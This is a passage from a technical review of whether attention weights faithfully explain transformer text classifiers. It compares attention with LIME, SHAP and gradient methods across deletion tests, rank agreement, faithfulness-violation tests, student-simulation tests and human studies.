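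| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Attention clearly beat random scores on film reviews but was hardly better than them on claim checking. On sentence pairs, the words it scored highest were less sufficient than random ones. Gradients had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all five tasks, and LIME had the highest. LIME's negative sufficiency on MultiRC means the classifier was more confident with only the top words than with the whole text.

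Attention did better at matching the words that people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.417 on film reviews against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. So the words people had marked were not the ones whose removal affected the classifier most.

Attention did much better when Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, tested a BERT-base classifier on full film reviews. Attention's comprehensiveness was 0.28, close to LIME's 0.32 and well above integrated gradients (0.17) and random scores (0.04). Its sufficiency was 0.11, against 0.06 for LIME and 0.29 for random scores. Wu and Ong, by contrast, found that using traced attention to choose which words to delete was little better than choosing them at random. Attention scores can be computed in many ways, and the result of a deletion test applies only to the method the researchers used.

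The two measures can also conflict with other deletion tests. *Decision flip*, for instance, measures the fraction of tokens that must be deleted before the predicted label changes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the explanations that score best on this test may have the worst sufficiency.

### Why deletion tests favour perturbation methods

Trying every pair of words in a review and choosing the pair whose removal lowers the probability most would, by definition, give the highest comprehensiveness possible for a pair. LIME and SHAP do something similar on a smaller scale, because they fit their scores to the classifier's outputs for texts with missing words. Pruthi and colleagues give this as the reason LIME came first on both measures.

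LIME's advantage in this test is fair if the reader wants to know what the classifier would do without certain words, because the test measures exactly that. It is less fair if the reader wants to know how BERT processed the complete review, because both LIME and the test would reflect any odd responses to texts with many words missing.

The same caution applies to a recent comparison on hate speech. In July 2026, Firmawan and Darnoto, in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, tested whether explanations hold up in different kinds of text. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on film reviews and separately on Twitter posts. For attention, they averaged the heads of the last layer and read the [CLS] row. They then masked the top tokens in 200 texts from each dataset and recorded the average change in the classifier's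 confidence. These are BERT's results, in percentage points:

| Tokens masked | Film reviews: SHAP | Film reviews: attention | Hate speech: SHAP | Hate speech: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | 11.3 | 14.2 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 24.1 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |

SHAP's top tokens changed BERT's confidence about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much as attention's did, on both kinds of text. SHAP also did better with the other three models. But the study has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much better than chance attention was. It also counts rises and falls in confidence the same way, so a word that worked against the prediction could improve the score.

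The hate-speech figures have a more basic problem. Only 5.8 percent of the posts are hate speech, so a classifier that always answered "not hate" would be right 94.2 percent of the time. All four models did worse, scoring between 85.1 and 91.3 percent. The paper also reports an accuracy of 87.4 percent and a macro F1 score of 85.9 for BERT. With that share of hate speech and that accuracy, macro F1 could be no higher than about 70, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or describe something else.

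Firmawan and Darnoto also report how consistent each method was across the two kinds of text, using 50 neutral sentences such as "This situation seems difficult to understand." For BERT, SHAP scored 0.61 and attention 0.44. But they define this score as the rank correlation between SHAP and attention, which would give one number per model, not two. Each score may instead compare a method's rankings from the film-review model with its rankings from the hate-speech model, but Firmawan and Darnoto don't say so. The scores are therefore weak evidence that attention is less consistent than SHAP.

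### Agreement with other explanation methods

Jain and Wallace's 2019 study counted attention's weak correlation with gradients as evidence against it, and Abnar and Zuidema used similar correlations in favour of rollout. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, asked whether such comparisons can show that an explanation is good or bad. They compared attention with five other methods:

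- LIME
- integrated gradients
- DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which estimate SHAP values by adapting integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on five datasets, with three seeds for each model, and explained 500 texts from each test set. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, and for the BiLSTM the raw weights of its single attention layer. These are the average values of Kendall's tau, leaving out pairs such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP that share an algorithm:

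| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the other methods | 0.181 | 0.166 |
| The other methods with one another | 0.428 | 0.109 |

On the BiLSTM, the other methods agreed with attention less than they agreed with one another. On DistilBERT, they agreed with attention slightly more than with one another. A Kendall's tau of 0.109 means that two methods put about 55 percent of word pairs in the same order, barely better than chance. On film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 on the BiLSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT.

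The arbitrary order of unimportant words lowers tau, but it can't account for all of this disagreement. For sentiment analysis, Pruthi and colleagues compared only the tenth of tokens that each method ranked highest. Random choices would overlap by 10 percent. LIME's tokens overlapped with the other methods' by 11 to 16 percent. Attention's tokens overlapped by 15 percent with LIME's, 24 percent with those from integrated gradients and 30 percent with those ranked by gradient size.

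If agreement were a valid test, at most one of these methods could be close to the right answer on DistilBERT, and the correlations would not show which. High agreement would not prove much either, because two methods can make the same mistake. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP had a tau between 0.39 and 0.55 on DistilBERT, largely because one is built on the other.

Neely and colleagues suggest that several rankings may be equally faithful, since a list of scores captures only a small part of what a network does. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, for example, it is unclear which should rank higher. But Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate SHAP values, and the tau between their rankings on DistilBERT was only 0.04 to 0.18, so some of the disagreement is probably estimation error.

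*Order in the Court* also shows how much DistilBERT's accuracy depends on its learned attention weights. With equal weights on all tokens, accuracy was 59.9 percent instead of 77.9 percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and 87.9 percent instead of 89.0 percent on film reviews. Film reviews are the most common test case for attention explanations, yet on this evidence DistilBERT can classify them almost as well without learned attention.

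In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), an extended version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues called on researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They recommended trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit their intuition for the task. That would help a content moderator who has to find the offending part of a post, but it tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. The 2021 version had recommended diagnostic tests of the explanation methods instead.

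### Words that count against the prediction

Attention weights don't show whether a word supports or opposes the predicted label. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They take the input x* with the largest score *w*, ignoring its sign, remove it and record the change in confidence:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

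The explanation fails when w(x*) · ΔC < 0, meaning that the attention weight and ΔC have opposite signs. One example is a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which the model labels negative. Suppose that "good" has the highest attention weight, and that removing it raises the probability of "negative" from 0.80 to 0.92. ΔC is then 0.80 − 0.92 = −0.12, while the weight is positive, so the explanation fails.

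Liu and colleagues ran the test on recurrent and convolutional networks with attention, and on two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, cutting off attention to it, and replacing it with [MASK] (or zeros for part of an image). The table gives the percentage of explanations that failed:

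| Method | Other attention networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Attention × gradient, traced through the layers | – | 21.2 |

In the transformers, the input with the most attention worked against the answer almost as often as a random input did, so attention gave almost no indication of whether an input helped or hurt. It did give some indication of how much an input mattered, since raw attention scores had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of each input's effect. Only attention × gradient traced through the layers had a higher correlation, at 0.43.

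Multiplying attention by gradients helps pick a better input and get its sign right. On Yelp reviews, raw attention failed for 31 percent of texts. Keeping the same top word but giving it the sign of its gradient reduced this to 16 percent. Using the size of the gradient to choose a different word, while still treating every word as supporting the prediction, reduced it to 15 percent. Doing both reduced it to 2 percent. However, input × gradient, which also gives signed scores, failed for half of the transformers' answers.

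The test counts any rise in confidence as a failure, whether it is 0.001 or 0.3, so some of the failures may involve inputs with almost no effect. A failure is also evidence against attention only if someone reads the weights as support for the label, because a classifier might reasonably attend to "good" to weigh it against "horrible". Neither transformer was a text-only BERT classifier, although failures also became more common in text models as the researchers added layers.

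### Formulas for a one-layer transformer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what attention, gradients and LIME measure in a network small enough to analyse exactly. It has one layer of *K* heads, and each head's output at [CLS] goes straight to a linear classifier. If *w* is the classifier's weights for a head, αₜ the attention from [CLS] to word *t*, and vₜ that word's value vector, the output is

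f = (1/K) Σₕ w · Σₜ αₜvₜ

The network predicts "positive" when *f* is above zero. The attention explanation for word *t* is the average (or the maximum) of αₜ over the heads. It leaves out *w* and vₜ, which determine whether attention to the word raises *f*, lowers it or has no effect.

The gradient with respect to the word's input vector includes both:

∇ₜf = (1/K) Σₕ αₜ [Wᵥᵀw + (w · (vₜ − o) / √d) Wₖᵀq]

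Here *o* is the head's output, *q* is the query at [CLS], *d* is the dimension of the query, and Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the square brackets is the effect of changing what the word contributes, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention it gets. Both are multiplied by αₜ, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate at all in simple networks.

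For long texts, LIME's score for a word is approximately

(3 / 2K) Σₕ w · (αₜvₜ − α̃ₜṽₜ)

where α̃ₜ and ṽₜ are the attention weight and value vector at the same position if the whole text consisted of [UNK], the token for unknown words that LIME uses here as its replacement. Take one head and suppose that the [UNK] part is zero. If "film" has an attention weight of 0.03 and w · v is 0, its LIME score is 0. If "dull" has a weight of 0.02 and w · v is −4, its LIME score is 1.5 × 0.02 × (−4) = −0.12. Attention ranks "film" first, but only "dull" affects the prediction, and it lowers the score for "positive".

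The formula also shows that LIME gives a word a score close to zero if the word contributes about as much as [UNK] would in its place, even if that contribution is large. The score therefore depends on the replacement token, which Lopardo and colleagues say users should choose carefully.

They conclude that gradients and LIME offer more valuable insights than attention weights alone. The formulas support this with regard to the information that attention weights lack, and they explain the kind of failure that Liu and colleagues measured. However, they apply to a much simpler network than BERT, with no residual connection or feed-forward network. The LIME result also assumes that the text is long and that no word occurs twice, although in experiments it held well for texts of a few dozen tokens, including texts with repeated words. The simpler network favours attention in one respect, because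 its vectors have not yet mixed. BERT's other 11 layers would not give a raw attention weight the sign or the value vector that it lacks.

### Training a student model on attention

Attention gets its best results in a test of whether explanations help another model learn to imitate the classifier. *Evaluating Explanations* uses a "teacher" classifier to label a set of reviews and trains "student" models to predict those labels. For each training review, some students also get the tenth of the tokens that an explanation method picked out. No student receives explanations during testing, so they can't give away the answer. The value of an explanation method is how much it improves the student's accuracy at predicting the teacher's labels.

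Pruthi and colleagues used a BERT-base teacher that labelled film reviews with 93.5 percent accuracy. The students learned from the explanations in one of two ways. Attention training pushed the student's own attention towards the highlighted tokens. Joint training had the student predict both the label and the highlighted tokens. These are the students' accuracies, in percent:

| Explanation | BERT student, attention training, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, joint training, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, joint training, 4,000 reviews |
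|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 |

Attention helped the BERT students more than any other method did, whether the explanations covered 5, 10, 20 or 40 percent of the tokens. LIME, which had ranked first in both deletion tests on the same task, helped them little. Across all students and tasks, the rankings from the student test had an average tau of only 0.39 with those from the deletion tests.

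Attention raised the accuracy of the BiLSTM student in the table by 7 points, even though this student has no attention layer and so could not copy the BERT teacher's attention directly, as a BERT student can. But random tokens raised it by 4.7 points, so most of the gain came from the extra training task and not from the choice of tokens. With 8,000 reviews, attention was the best method for this student too, at 88.3 percent against 86.4 percent for random tokens.

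The test also doesn't reward explanations that merely reveal the label. One such explanation always highlights the first tokens of positive reviews and the next ones of negative reviews. It would get a perfect score if students could see it during the test, but they can't, and it lowered the BERT student's accuracy in the first column to 82.8 percent.

However, the highlighted words can help the student even if the teacher didn't rely on them, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simpler network. Highlights made by people rather than a model raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 percent with 600 reviews. This test is therefore good evidence that attention picks out informative words in film reviews, but weaker evidence that those words drove BERT's predictions.

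The benefit may also depend on how the student uses the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) ran a newer version of the test on question answering, in which either a language model read the explanations while guessing the answers or a smaller student learned from them in training. For explanations that put word scores into a fixed sentence template, the gains differed between the two setups, and the two sets of results were weakly or even negatively correlated.

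### Do attention explanations help people?

Pruthi and colleagues also tried their test on people. They showed 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews with the model's predictions and highlighted words, then asked them to guess the model's predictions for 20 reviews without highlights. The model had misclassified half of the reviews, so a worker who simply judged the sentiment correctly would match its predictions only half the time.

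Workers who had seen attention highlights guessed 69 percent correctly, compared with 68 percent for LIME and 75 percent for random highlights. With ten people in each group, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the random-highlight group may have scored highest by chance. The study provides no evidence that people learned anything about the model from attention highlights, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

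*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that the test with student models was not meant to reproduce the study of people, and that their results were very different. The models learned from thousands of examples, while the people learned from 40. Bhan and colleagues' experiment with film texts had also found only small differences between attention and random shading, although it measured how quickly people could classify the texts, not how well they could predict a model's output.

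### Moving attention and watching the output

Most of these tests change the text, but *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) changed the attention. In text-generating models, attention to earlier words falls steeply with distance. The study tested whether directing more attention to "function tokens" (articles, prepositions and punctuation) would help these models use earlier context.

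The intervention adds a constant δ to the scores for function tokens before softmax, in every layer and head. Setting δ = 2 multiplies a function token's weight relative to other tokens by e², or about 7.4. The measured average weight on function tokens rose by only 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

Performance did not rise with it. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. LLaMA-3.2-3B appeared to get worse, though that result comes from only two seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond that, so the net effect was about zero.

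Adding a comma at a clause boundary did less harm than adding other words. In GPT-2, a comma lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens away by 0.007, whereas a random content word lowered it by 0.029. The paper concludes that function tokens matter because of the information their vectors collect rather than the attention they receive. On this view, a heatmap of attention to commas would describe the model without explaining why the commas are useful.

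That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. They also applied the same bonus to every head, so benefits in some heads could have cancelled out damage in others. Finally, the models had never trained with such a bonus, and Wiegreffe and Pinter raised this objection to weights set by hand in 2019.

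The study's second argument uses a memory test in which a model has to pick the right name from four facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. Attention at that distance had fallen by 82 percent in OPT and 90 percent in LLaMA, so the model whose attention fell less also scored higher, although the paper describes the gap in scores as the opposite of what their attention would predict. The results within each model are harder to explain by attention, because both models did better as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, while their attention fell. However, the test also spread the four facts further apart as the distance increased, which may have made them easier to distinguish.
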